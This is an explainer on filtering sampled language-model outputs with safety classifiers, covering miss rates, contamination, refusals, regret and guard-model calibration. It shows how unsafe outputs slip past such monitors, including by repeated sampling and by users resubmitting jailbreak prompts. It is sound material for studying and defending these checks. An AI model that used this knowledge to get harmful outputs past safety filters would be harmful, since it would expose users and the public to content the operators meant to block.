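# Filtering sampled outputs with a learned safety classifier: missed unsafe outputs, refusals and regret

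## Sampling several outputs, filtering them and returning one

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so running the same prompt twice usually produces two different texts. One may be better than the other, and on some prompts only one may be harmful. Operators can therefore sample several outputs and show the user only one. When they use a learned model of quality to choose, the method is called best-of-N, where N is the number of samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as among the most widely used ways to get better answers from a model without retraining it.

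An output with a high quality score can still be unsafe. A typical remedy is to apply a safety classifier before the ranking. The classifier is a separate model, trained on labelled examples, that estimates whether an output is safe. Outputs with too low a safety score are discarded, and the one with the highest quality score among the rest is returned. This method is called filtered best-of-N. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) call it constrained best-of-N in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, and analyse what happens when the classifier errs. An unsafe output that the classifier misses is returned only if it also ranks first, which depends on the model that scores quality.

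### From prompt to returned output

The procedure has five steps.

1. A prompt arrives, and the language model generates N candidate outputs, each independently of the others.
2. The safety classifier gives every candidate a safety score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the classifier judges the output safer.
3. The system compares each score with a threshold, b, and discards every candidate that falls below it. A higher b is stricter.
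4. A reward model, which is a learned model that scores how good an output is, ranks the survivors. The system returns the one at the top.
5. If no candidate survives, the system returns a refusal. Papers also call this abstention.

The candidates in step 1 are sampled independently, which matters for the mathematics. They all come from the same distribution, and no candidate's score influences how the model writes the next one. Wachi and colleagues restrict their theory to this case, so it does not cover tree search or systems that revise their own drafts.

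In their main experiment, they sampled 256 outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of 893 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, estimated the probability that each output was unsafe, and the safety score was one minus that probability. With b at 0.95, an output passed only if its estimated probability of being unsafe was 5% or less. About 83% of the outputs still passed on the prompts set aside for calibration. A reward model called Beaver then ranked the outputs that passed.

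### Where operators use it

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) introduced LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that used one network both to generate candidate responses and to score them. It dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by a weighted sum of predicted sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, and returned the top one. Sensibleness counted three times as much as either of the other two ratings.

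The filter can test for something other than safety. According to R&D World, Anthropic scored 82% on a 500-problem coding benchmark by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke visible regression tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. In safety research, filtering outputs with a fixed threshold and returning the most helpful one left is common enough that *Safety Game* (2025), which proposes a more elaborate selection rule, treats it as the natural simple baseline.

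Many deployed systems filter outputs without ranking them. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes the common arrangement as a generator paired with a classifier that screens each output and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* likewise describes classifiers that look for dangerous inputs and outputs, especially those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A system that screens a single output is the case N = 1. Everything about the classifier's misses applies to it, but ranking has an effect only when the operator samples more than one candidate.

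Developers also run such filters to build training data. Thoppilan and colleagues used LaMDA's own safety and quality scores to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000, then trained the model on those. An unsafe turn that the filter misses goes into the next round of training instead of to a user.

### True safety, true quality and their proxies

Ideally, the pipeline would return the output with the highest true quality among those that are truly safe. It has no direct access to either property, so it uses the safety score in place of true safety and the reward model's score in place of true quality. Both scores are proxies learned from examples, and both are wrong on some outputs.

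Huang and colleagues give the correctness of a mathematical proof and the helpfulness of a chat reply as examples of true quality. A proof can be checked, but there is no checker for helpfulness or for the true safety of open-ended text. Thoppilan and colleagues counted an output as safe if, for every safety objective, at least two of three crowdworkers saw no violation. Wachi and colleagues measured safety with a second classifier, from the HarmBench evaluation suite, and quality with the language model GPT-5-mini, but they treat neither as ground truth. A measured "miss" in their experiments is therefore an output that Llama Guard accepted and the HarmBench classifier flagged. This count omits unsafe outputs that both classifiers accepted and includes safe outputs that Llama Guard accepted but the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged.

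### Four outcomes and two ways of naming them

Filtering has four possible outcomes, and the literature has two opposite conventions for naming them.

| Output | Classifier's decision | Name if "positive" means unsafe | Name if "positive" means safe or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Accepts | False negative, or miss | False positive |
| Unsafe | Rejects | True positive | True negative |
| Safe | Accepts | True negative | True positive |
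| Safe | Rejects | False positive | False negative |

From here on, "positive" means unsafe. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it rejects. Both rates depend on the threshold.

Ball and Haupt follow this convention, and so does Anthropic, whose "false positives" are normal content that its classifiers flagged. Work on verifiers, programs or models that check whether an answer is correct, uses the opposite convention. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. Wachi and colleagues apply the verifier convention to safety, so their "false positives" are unsafe outputs that got through. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using the terms "false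 acceptance" and "false rejection".

This clash in terminology can reverse the meaning of a claim. Anthropic reported that it had reduced its classifiers' false positives by a factor of ten since first describing them, meaning that they interrupt fewer harmless conversations. A reader used to the verifier literature would think that ten times fewer dangerous outputs get through, which Anthropic did not claim.

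Scores also run in opposite directions. Ball and Haupt's score rises with danger, and their filter rejects any output that scores at or above the cut-off, so raising their cut-off makes the filter more lenient.

### A three-class example

Wachi and colleagues illustrate their theory with an artificial model whose outputs fall into three classes, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

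| Class | Share of sampled outputs | Safety score | Decision at b = 0.8 | True value | Spread of the reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | 0.95 | Accept | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, missed | 1% | 0.90 | Accept | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, caught | 60% | 0.05 | Reject | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last column is the standard deviation of a random error that the reward model adds to the true value. The assumption that it is five times as large for the missed class as for the safe one lets ranking select the missed outputs as N grows.

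Unsafe outputs make up 61% of all samples, and the classifier misses 1 percentage point of these, so its FNR is 1/61, or about 1.6%. The pass rate q is the probability that the classifier accepts a single sampled output. It accepts all the safe outputs, which are 39% of samples, so q = 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.40. The contamination rate κ is the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe before any ranking, which is 0.01/0.40 = 2.5%. The FNR is a fraction of all unsafe outputs and κ is a fraction of all accepted outputs, so at the same FNR, κ would be far lower if the generator rarely produced unsafe outputs.

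The classifier in this example never rejects a safe output, so the FPR is zero, and any threshold above 0.90 and up to 0.95 would remove the missed class without rejecting any safe outputs. With real scores, safe and unsafe outputs overlap, so a threshold strict enough to remove every unsafe output would also reject some safe ones. The example is therefore useful for following a miss through the ranking, but not for working out how many safe outputs a stricter threshold would reject.

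### Sampling N at once or redrawing until one passes

Some systems have no reward model. They sample an output, check it, and sample again if it fails, until one passes or the budget of N samples runs out. This is equivalent to filtered best-of-N with the ranking replaced by a random pick. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows in a proof that choosing uniformly among the accepted candidates amounts to putting all N in random order and taking the first accepted one.

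For a given prompt, then, the two procedures refuse equally often and return unsafe outputs equally often. In the three-class example, each sample fails with probability 0.6, so the chance of a refusal is 0.6 to the power N, which is 60% with one sample, 13% with four and 0.6% with ten. The share of unsafe outputs among those returned stays at κ, 2.5%, for any N. Redrawing needs fewer samples because it stops at the first output that passes, after 2.5 samples on average if there is no cap. Because it never compares passing outputs, a larger N does not improve the quality of what it returns, but it also avoids amplification, the rise of the unsafe share above κ that ranking can cause.

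Redrawing has its own weakness, which is visible only across many prompts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that models rewrote until they passed a set of unit tests. Some wrong programs pass, and further resampling does not make this less likely, so more computation cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when accepting a wrong program carried a penalty.

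Safety filters have the same problem with prompts that the model hardly ever answers safely. Suppose every output for a prompt is unsafe and the classifier misses the same 1.6% of them. A single attempt returns an unsafe output 1.6% of the time and otherwise correctly refuses. The chance of returning an unsafe output rises to about 15% with ten attempts and about 81% with a hundred. Repeated attempts therefore replace correct refusals with harmful answers, even without a reward model. Sampling a hundred outputs at once gives the same 81% chance.

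### Regret, and the price of harm

Counting unsafe outputs is not enough to compare two pipelines, since one that always refuses has none. Regret puts both kinds of failure on one scale. It is the expected value lost against a chooser who knows true safety and true quality:

Regret = V − E[v]

V is the value of the best truly safe choice, and E[v] is the average value of what the pipeline returns. A safe output is worth its true quality, a refusal is worth 0, and an unsafe output is worth −H regardless of its quality, with H measured in the same units as quality. If the model can produce nothing safe, the best choice is to refuse, and V is 0.

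In the three-class example, V is 0.8. With a single sample, the pipeline returns a safe output 39% of the time, which contributes 0.312, and an unsafe one 1% of the time, which subtracts 0.01 × H. Regret is therefore 0.488 + 0.01 × H. If H is 1, nearly all of the regret comes from refusals, and the operator should sample more or loosen the filter. If H is 100, the same pipeline has a regret of 1.488, and two thirds of it comes from the 1% of cases where the classifier misses an unsafe output.

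A reward model cannot supply H. Huang and colleagues define regret as a shortfall in true reward, which in their framework never goes below zero, so even the worst output loses only the value of a good answer. That is reasonable for mathematics problems. Wachi and colleagues measure regret the same way in their bound, with no separate penalty for harm. In their own example, this gives a missed unsafe output a value of 0.2, so if a refusal is worth 0, the pipeline would do better to return the unsafe output than to refuse. Their rubric for GPT-5-mini does penalise unsafe answers, but it gives them 0, the same score as a useless reply.

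The right H depends on the deployment. It is small where the worst failure is a rude reply and very large where the output might help someone build a weapon, and using a single H for all unsafe outputs is a simplification. Ball and Haupt note that they do not know deployers' utility functions, so they leave the values of passing and filtering general and look for changes that improve both helpfulness and harmlessness. This works when such changes exist, but moving a fixed classifier's threshold to miss fewer unsafe outputs usually means rejecting more safe ones, and an operator cannot judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile without choosing a value for H.

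## How a threshold on the safety score lets unsafe outputs through

### Overlapping scores and the ROC curve

In practice, the scores of safe and unsafe outputs overlap. For example, an unsafe output in unusual wording can score higher than a safe answer about medication doses. Raising the threshold therefore lets fewer unsafe outputs through but rejects more safe ones.

*UniScale* (2026) measured this kind of overlap in a correctness verifier's scores for 105,840 answers to 210 questions. The scores of wrong answers were widely spread rather than concentrated at the top of the scale, but some were still above a threshold that most correct answers passed.

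Making b stricter lowers the FNR but raises the FPR. Suppose that, on a suitably stretched scale, safe and unsafe scores follow two bell curves of equal width with centres 2.93 standard deviations apart. If b is set to give an FNR of 10%, the FPR is 5%. A stricter b that cuts the FNR to 1% raises the FPR to 27%, and cutting the FNR to 0.1% means rejecting more than half of all safe outputs.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off. Each point on it is one threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the share of unsafe outputs that the filter rejects, 1 − FNR, on the vertical axis. At b = 0 the filter accepts everything, so the point is in the bottom left corner. Raising b moves the point up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where the filter rejects everything. Random scores would give a diagonal line, and better classifiers bend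 the curve towards the top left. Changing b only moves the point along the curve, so getting a better curve requires a better classifier or safe and unsafe outputs that are easier to tell apart.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines this area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Safety scores are higher for safer outputs, so here it is the probability that a random safe output scores higher than a random unsafe one. The bell curves above have an area of 0.98. The verifier in *UniScale* reached 0.81. If its scores for correct and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 5% of correct answers would accept about 66% of wrong ones.

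Pooling outputs from many prompts can also overstate how well a classifier performs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined a verifier for software patches on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The verifier's area under the curve was 0.79 over all patches but 0.75 among patches for the same bug, because it tended to give higher scores to every patch for an easy bug. The lower figure is the relevant one, because the system has to separate outputs to the same prompt.

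### From error rates to contamination

The contamination rate κ depends on both error rates and on p, the share of the model's outputs to a given prompt that are unsafe. A sampled output can pass the filter in two ways. It can be unsafe and missed, with probability p·FNR, or it can be safe and correctly accepted, with probability (1 − p)(1 − FPR). The pass rate q is the sum, and κ is the missed part as a share of it:

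q = p·FNR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)

κ = p·FNR / q

For example, a filter with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 5% might screen a model's outputs for two prompts. The first is an ordinary medical question, for which 2% of the outputs are unsafe. The second is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training, for which 60% are unsafe.

- Of 1,000 outputs to the medical question, 20 are unsafe and 2 of those pass. Of the 980 safe ones, 931 pass. κ is 2/933, or about 0.2%.
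- Of 1,000 outputs to the jailbreak, 600 are unsafe and 60 of those pass. Of the 400 safe ones, 380 pass. κ is 60/440, or about 13.6%.

The classifier and the threshold are the same in both cases, yet contamination is about 64 times higher on the jailbreak.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a version of this result for correctness that is easier to compute mentally. A filter multiplies the odds of a good output by the acceptance rate for good outputs divided by the acceptance rate for bad ones, which here is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. For the jailbreak, the odds of a safe output are 2 to 3 before filtering and 19 to 3 after it. Reducing κ to 1% on that prompt would take a ratio of almost 150, which at the same FPR requires an FNR of about 0.6%. False positives also raise κ: if the filter rejected half of all safe outputs and still missed 10% of unsafe ones, κ on the jailbreak would rise to 23%, because fewer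 safe outputs would pass the filter.

With the bell curves from before, the same two prompts look like this as the threshold gets stricter:

| FNR | FPR | κ, medical question | κ, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9% | 0.41% | 23.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.21% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.11% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 27% | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

The strictest threshold in the table leaves the jailbreak about as contaminated as the medical question is under the most lenient one.

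A benchmark average hides this. Suppose that 99 prompts in 100 resemble the medical question and one resembles the jailbreak. With one sample per prompt, 0.28% of all accepted outputs are unsafe, but the jailbreaks supply 23% of those unsafe outputs from 1% of the prompts. The same filter would average 4.5% on a test set that was half jailbreaks, because the average depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the filter.

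Measured data vary at least as much from prompt to prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts produce a correct answer to 61% of the problems, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The verifier's errors are also concentrated on a few problems. On CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but many for a few.

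### Drawing again after a rejection

As in the three-class example, drawing more samples without ranking them lowers the chance of a refusal, which is (1 − q)^N, and leaves the unsafe share of the returned outputs at κ. The probability that the system returns something unsafe is therefore κ(1 − (1 − q)^N), which grows with N because refusals become rarer. For the jailbreak:

| Samples | Refusal | Safe output returned | Unsafe output returned |
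|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 38.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 59.3% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 77.9% | 12.3% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 86.4% | 13.6% |

Redrawing until an output passes more than doubles the rate of unsafe releases, from 6% to 13.6%, even though each check is as accurate as before. On the medical question, drawing a second sample when the first is rejected cuts refusals from 6.7% to 0.4% and raises unsafe releases only from 0.20% to 0.21%.

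*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes the same limit for correctness. If a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, accuracy converges to the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The paper calls the improvement from filtering the "verifier gain". This measure can be misleading for safety. The filter raises the share of safe outputs from 40% to 86% on the jailbreak and from 98% to 99.8% on the medical question, so the gain is larger on the jailbreak even though more unsafe outputs still get through there.

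Suppose a safe answer is worth 1, a refusal is still worth 0 and an unsafe output is worth −H. On a single prompt, whether another draw is worthwhile doesn't depend on how many outputs have already been rejected. After four rejections, the fifth draw has the same odds as the first. For the jailbreak, drawing is worthwhile as long as H is below 6.3. Above that, the best number of draws is zero. For the medical question, the break-even H is about 465.

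A best number in between appears when the system cannot tell which kind of prompt it has. The filter rejects 56% of outputs to the jailbreak and 6.7% of outputs to the medical question, so every rejection is evidence that the prompt is the jailbreak. With 99 medical questions to one jailbreak, the figures change quickly:

| Draw | Chance that the prompt is the jailbreak, given that all earlier draws failed | Unsafe share of outputs accepted at this draw |
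|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 41% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 86% | 10.1% |

If H is 100, the first two draws are worth making on average and the third is not.

### Tests with imperfect verifiers

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in code in 2024. They collected 200 programs per model for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the original unit tests as the filter and a much larger test suite to check which programs were correct. A correct program earned 1 point, finding no passing program earned 0, and a wrong program that passed the filter lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the scenario. They shuffled the order of the samples 1,000 times and averaged the result for every possible cap on attempts. With a penalty of 4 points, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough,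 the best cap was zero attempts.

They were at first surprised that the share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts, since each draw is independent of the last. The explanation was that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between. Their appendix gives fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B:

- On the 58% of tasks that count as easy, 87% of its programs are correct.
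- On the remaining 42%, only 13% are correct.
- The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

By the formula above, κ is 3.6% on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. Of the programs accepted at the first attempt, 16% are wrong, rising to 42% at the second and 58% at the third. If the loss from a wrong program equals the gain from a correct one, the operator should stop after two attempts. The models are old and the exact limits on attempts are of historical interest, but the effect requires only a mixture of easy and hard prompts and a filter that sometimes errs.

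*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, from October 2026, turns the arithmetic into a forecasting tool. For one generator and a random pick among accepted candidates, its success formula is, in the notation used here:

P(correct output returned) = (1 − κ)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

The ceiling is 1 − κ, however many samples are drawn. The paper also proves that with few samples, filtering works almost as well as it would with a perfect verifier, because the loss from wrong acceptances is at most the number of samples, N, times the false negative rate (FNR). A pilot with few samples can therefore fail to reveal the problem at all.

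The paper's test of the formula on real errors used 80,403 programs for CodeContests, which were run against the public tests and checked against the full test sets. Error rates estimated from pilots of 8 to 64 samples per problem were used to predict success for up to 8,192 samples. The predictions were off by 2.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for a power law, a standard curve for extrapolating such results. The gap was wider with a simulated verifier, at 1.9 points against 7.6, because the power law predicted further growth after success had reached its ceiling. The formula assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so it would fail for a model that keeps producing near-copies of one wrong answer.

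Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Mining or Synthesis?* that accepted answers are more often wrong on prompts that need many draws. They sampled up to eight answers per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B and used a verifier that compared only the final answer with a reference. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one failure. Three mathematics PhDs, who did not know which group each answer came from, rated 100 accepted answers per group. They judged 28% to be wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight.

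With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. The percentages themselves are harder to interpret, because the raters also marked answers as failures when they reached the right result by unsound reasoning, which a check of the final answer cannot catch. Rao and colleagues also prove that the first accepted answer is more likely to be wrong the later it comes, under the simpler conditions that the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones.

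*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) tested a learned score with a fixed threshold, which is closer to a safety filter than unit tests are. A small language model continued film reviews, and the system was meant to accept only continuations with positive sentiment. As N rose from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable continuations it accepted rose from 104 to 210. The paper's figure of 1,000 test prompts is inconsistent with its reported precision of 88% at N = 32, so the doubling is safer to rely on than any rate. Part of the increase may come from ranking, since the system returned the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one.

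### Error rates that change with the generator

The FNR at a given threshold depends on the generator as well as the filter. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used HumanEval's original tests as the filter and found that they accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and this rate was 0.97. More capable models make subtler mistakes, so simple tests catch fewer of them.

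The paper presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they reported the opposite trend, with more wrong programs among the accepted outputs of weaker models. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model's errors can get through more often and still make up a smaller share of its accepted programs, since it makes far fewer errors. For example, if 90% of Vicuna-7B's programs and 10% of GPT-4o's are wrong, and the tests accept every correct program, the FNRs above give a κ of about 12% for Vicuna-7B and 3% for GPT-4o.

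At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed more often than wrong answers from the 8B version for 16 of 19 reward models. The difference disappeared when the researchers reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. An operator who upgrades the generator without changing the threshold b may therefore unknowingly run a more lenient filter.

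Running the check several times helps less than the odds formula suggests, because real errors are not independent. If they were, two filters, each with a ratio of 9.5, would together multiply the odds of a safe output by about 90. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used eight language models to judge answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, which slightly worsened the ratio. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls raised the success rate at 64 samples by 4.8 percentage points, compared with the 10 points forecast from the judges' average error rates. The forecast was too high because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the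 question.

### From correctness to safety

The formulas for q, κ and refusals apply unchanged to a safety filter, since they use only acceptance probabilities and independent draws. Many rejections should also still suggest a bad prompt, provided that prompts differ widely in p and the filter rejects more outputs where p is high. However, none of these experiments tested a classifier for harmful content, so their error rates are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a safety filter.

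*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* counts an abstention as a failure, so on a single task more samples can never reduce success. But when the prompt is a jailbreak, a refusal may be exactly what the operator wants. The extra releases in the jailbreak table are then a loss, though a correctness benchmark would count them as progress because safe answers also increase.

Users can also redraw by resubmitting a prompt. Someone who wants a harmful output will keep trying after a safe answer, so the ceiling at κ does not protect against them. If each submission of the jailbreak has an independent 6% chance of returning something unsafe, ten submissions produce at least one unsafe output 46% of the time, and fifty do so 95% of the time. Limiting the system to one sample per request slows this down but does not prevent it.

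Missed unsafe outputs are also harder to measure, because safety has no equivalent of a larger test suite. When Rao and colleagues had two language models judge accepted answers from the same groups of problems, the models' judgments gave error rates two to four times lower than the human experts' did. If an operator audits a safety filter only with another model, the audit could understate the rate of missed unsafe outputs by a similar factor, though nobody has shown that the factor is the same for harmful content.

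The coding experiments apply the same penalty to every wrong program that passes, and the FNR likewise counts every missed unsafe output once, regardless of severity.

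## Why errors on the worst outputs matter more than average accuracy

Developers usually summarise a safety classifier by its average error or accuracy on a test set, but neither figure shows which outputs the errors fall on. Suppose a safe output should score 1 and an unsafe one 0, and two classifiers both have a mean squared error of 0.01. One is off by 0.1 on every output, so it scores unsafe outputs at 0.1 and accepts none of them at a threshold of b = 0.8. The other is exactly right on 99% of outputs but gives the remaining 1%, all of them unsafe, a score of 1, so it accepts them at every threshold.

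### What a low average error guarantees

A low average error does still limit contamination. Let ε be the classifier's root-mean-square error, so that ε² is the average squared difference between the safety score and the true value of 1 or 0. Wachi and colleagues derive a limit on the contamination rate κ from it:

1. An accepted unsafe output has a true value of 0 and a score of at least b, so its squared error is at least b².
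2. Let η be the chance that a single draw is both unsafe and accepted. These outputs alone contribute at least η·b² to ε², so η can be at most ε²/b².
3. κ is η divided by the pass rate q, which gives

κ ≤ ε²/(b²q)

In the three-class example, the classifier is off by 0.05 on 99% of samples and by 0.90 on the missed 1%, so ε² is about 0.0106. With b = 0.8 and q = 0.40, the bound is about 4.1%, while the true κ is 2.5%. The bound is too high partly because it assumes an error of 0.8 for each miss when the actual error is 0.9, and partly because it includes the small errors on all the other outputs as if they came from misses. If every safe output scored exactly 1 and every unsafe one exactly b, the bound would equal κ, so ε, b and q alone cannot give a tighter bound.

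The bound becomes useless once ε² reaches b²q, because it then allows κ to be 100%. This happens most easily on prompts where few outputs pass. A stricter threshold raises b² but lowers q, so it does not always tighten the bound. Moving b from 0.8 to 0.95 raises b² by 41%, but the bound loosens if q falls by more than 29%. Neither b nor q can exceed 1, so the bound never falls below ε².

### The chance of a miss among N candidates

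A pipeline can return a missed unsafe output only if at least one of its N candidates is one. For independent draws, this gives

P(missed unsafe output returned) ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^N ≤ Nη

When η is 1%, the limit is 9.6% for ten candidates and 63% for a hundred. The limit holds for any way of choosing among the candidates, because its derivation does not use their ranking.

Choosing randomly among the accepted candidates keeps the unsafe share far below this limit. In the three-class example, where η is also 1%, the share never exceeds κ. But Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which ranking reaches the limit. The reward model scores the missed unsafe output slightly above the safe one, so the pipeline returns the unsafe output whenever it is among the candidates. This can happen even when the reward model's average error is arbitrarily small. How close a real reward model comes to the limit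 depends on the upper tails of its scores.

The simpler limit, Nη, doesn't require independent draws. It also covers systems that revise their own drafts, provided that each candidate's chance of being both unsafe and accepted is at most η. But revising drafts to raise their safety scores could increase η, so an operator would have to measure η on the revised drafts.

Large N therefore requires a very low miss rate. With 100 candidates, η has to be about 1 in 100,000 to guarantee that at most 0.1% of requests return an unsafe output, however the candidates are ranked. That means an FNR of 0.05% for the medical question from the previous section, where 2% of outputs are unsafe, and about 0.0017% for the jailbreak, where 60% are.

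### Weighting misses by severity

These limits ignore severity. To include it, an operator can divide unsafe outputs into classes and apply Nη to each class separately. The chance of returning a missed output from a given class is at most N times the share of draws in that class times the classifier's FNR on it. Multiplying by the harm and adding up the classes gives

Expected harm ≤ N × Σ (frequency × FNR × harm)

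Here is an example with two classes:

| Class | Share of draws | FNR | Harm if returned | Contribution per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Severe | 0.01% | 30% | 1,000 | 0.03 |

The overall FNR is 10.2%, almost the same as the FNR on mild outputs, because only one unsafe output in a hundred is severe. Yet severe outputs account for 97% of the total of 0.031. With ten candidates, expected harm is at most 0.31 per request.

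The overall FNR is a poor guide to improving this classifier. Halving the FNR on mild outputs would cut the overall FNR to about 5.2% but reduce the harm limit by less than 2%. Halving the FNR on severe outputs would leave the overall FNR at about 10% but cut the harm limit by almost half.

Using one average value of H for all unsafe outputs doesn't solve the problem either. The average unsafe output in the table has a harm of about 11, but the average missed one has a harm of about 30, because the classifier misses severe outputs three times as often. Multiplying the overall miss rate by 11 would therefore underestimate the harm by a factor of almost three.

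There is little evidence on whether real classifiers miss severe outputs more often than milder ones. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a guard that checks AI agents' plans before they act. On a synthetic test set, it missed six of 103 unsafe plans, and all six were plans it should have blocked outright instead of sending back for revision or confirmation. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the overall miss rate of 5.8% doesn't show that all the misses were in this class.

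### Confident errors in guard models

Guard models are language models trained as safety classifiers. Researchers often measure the calibration of these models, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

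In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. When the models classified responses, their average expected calibration error ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Llama Guard 3, the filter in Wachi and colleagues' main experiment, averaged 24.0%. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 and two other guards made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

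In *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues compared newer guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard, which estimates whether a text is more likely under the label "safe" or "unsafe". The table gives averages over seven test sets for eight of the 13 models.

| Guard model | ECE | Mean squared error (ε²) | Log loss | Upper limit on errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
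| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 | 10.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 | 12.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 | 13.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 0.119 | 0.40 | 14.6% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 | 12.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 | 13.9% |

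Lek and colleagues measured the share of all examples that each guard got wrong with over 90% confidence, but they show the results only in a chart. LLaDA-Guard's share is low and Qwen3Guard's is substantially higher. The last column instead gives an upper bound based on the mean squared error, ε². Each error made with over 90% confidence has a squared error of at least 0.81, so the share of such errors cannot exceed ε²/0.81. The true shares may be much lower.

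Log loss shows extremely confident errors that are hard to see in the other columns. A wrong prediction adds 2.3 to the total log loss at 90% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, while its squared error rises only from 0.81 to almost 1. Llama Guard 4 has a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times the log loss, which suggests that some of Llama Guard 4's errors are extremely confident.

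Averaging over test sets hides further differences. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 2.5% on one set of responses and 26.6% on another, BeaverTails.

*SafeLens* (2026) describes a video guard whose fast first stage was at least 90% confident on 67.4% of its validation samples and right on 94.9% of those. About 3.4% of all samples were therefore confident errors, even though the stage's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 5.4%.

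The average-error bound is of little practical use at these values of ε². If Llama Guard 3 also had an ε² of 0.098 on the outputs for Wachi and colleagues' calibration prompts, then with b = 0.95 and the 83% pass rate from those prompts, the bound would allow a κ of 13%. It would be useless for any prompt on which fewer than about 11% of outputs pass, and the limit Nη would exceed 100% at ten candidates.

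Perfect calibration would give a better guarantee. If 95% of outputs scored 0.95 were safe, and likewise for every other score, κ could not exceed 1 − b, or 5%. Wachi and colleagues measured κ at about 9% with a single sample per prompt. Either Llama Guard 3 is overconfident on these prompts, or the HarmBench classifier, which supplied the safety labels, wrongly flagged some safe outputs.

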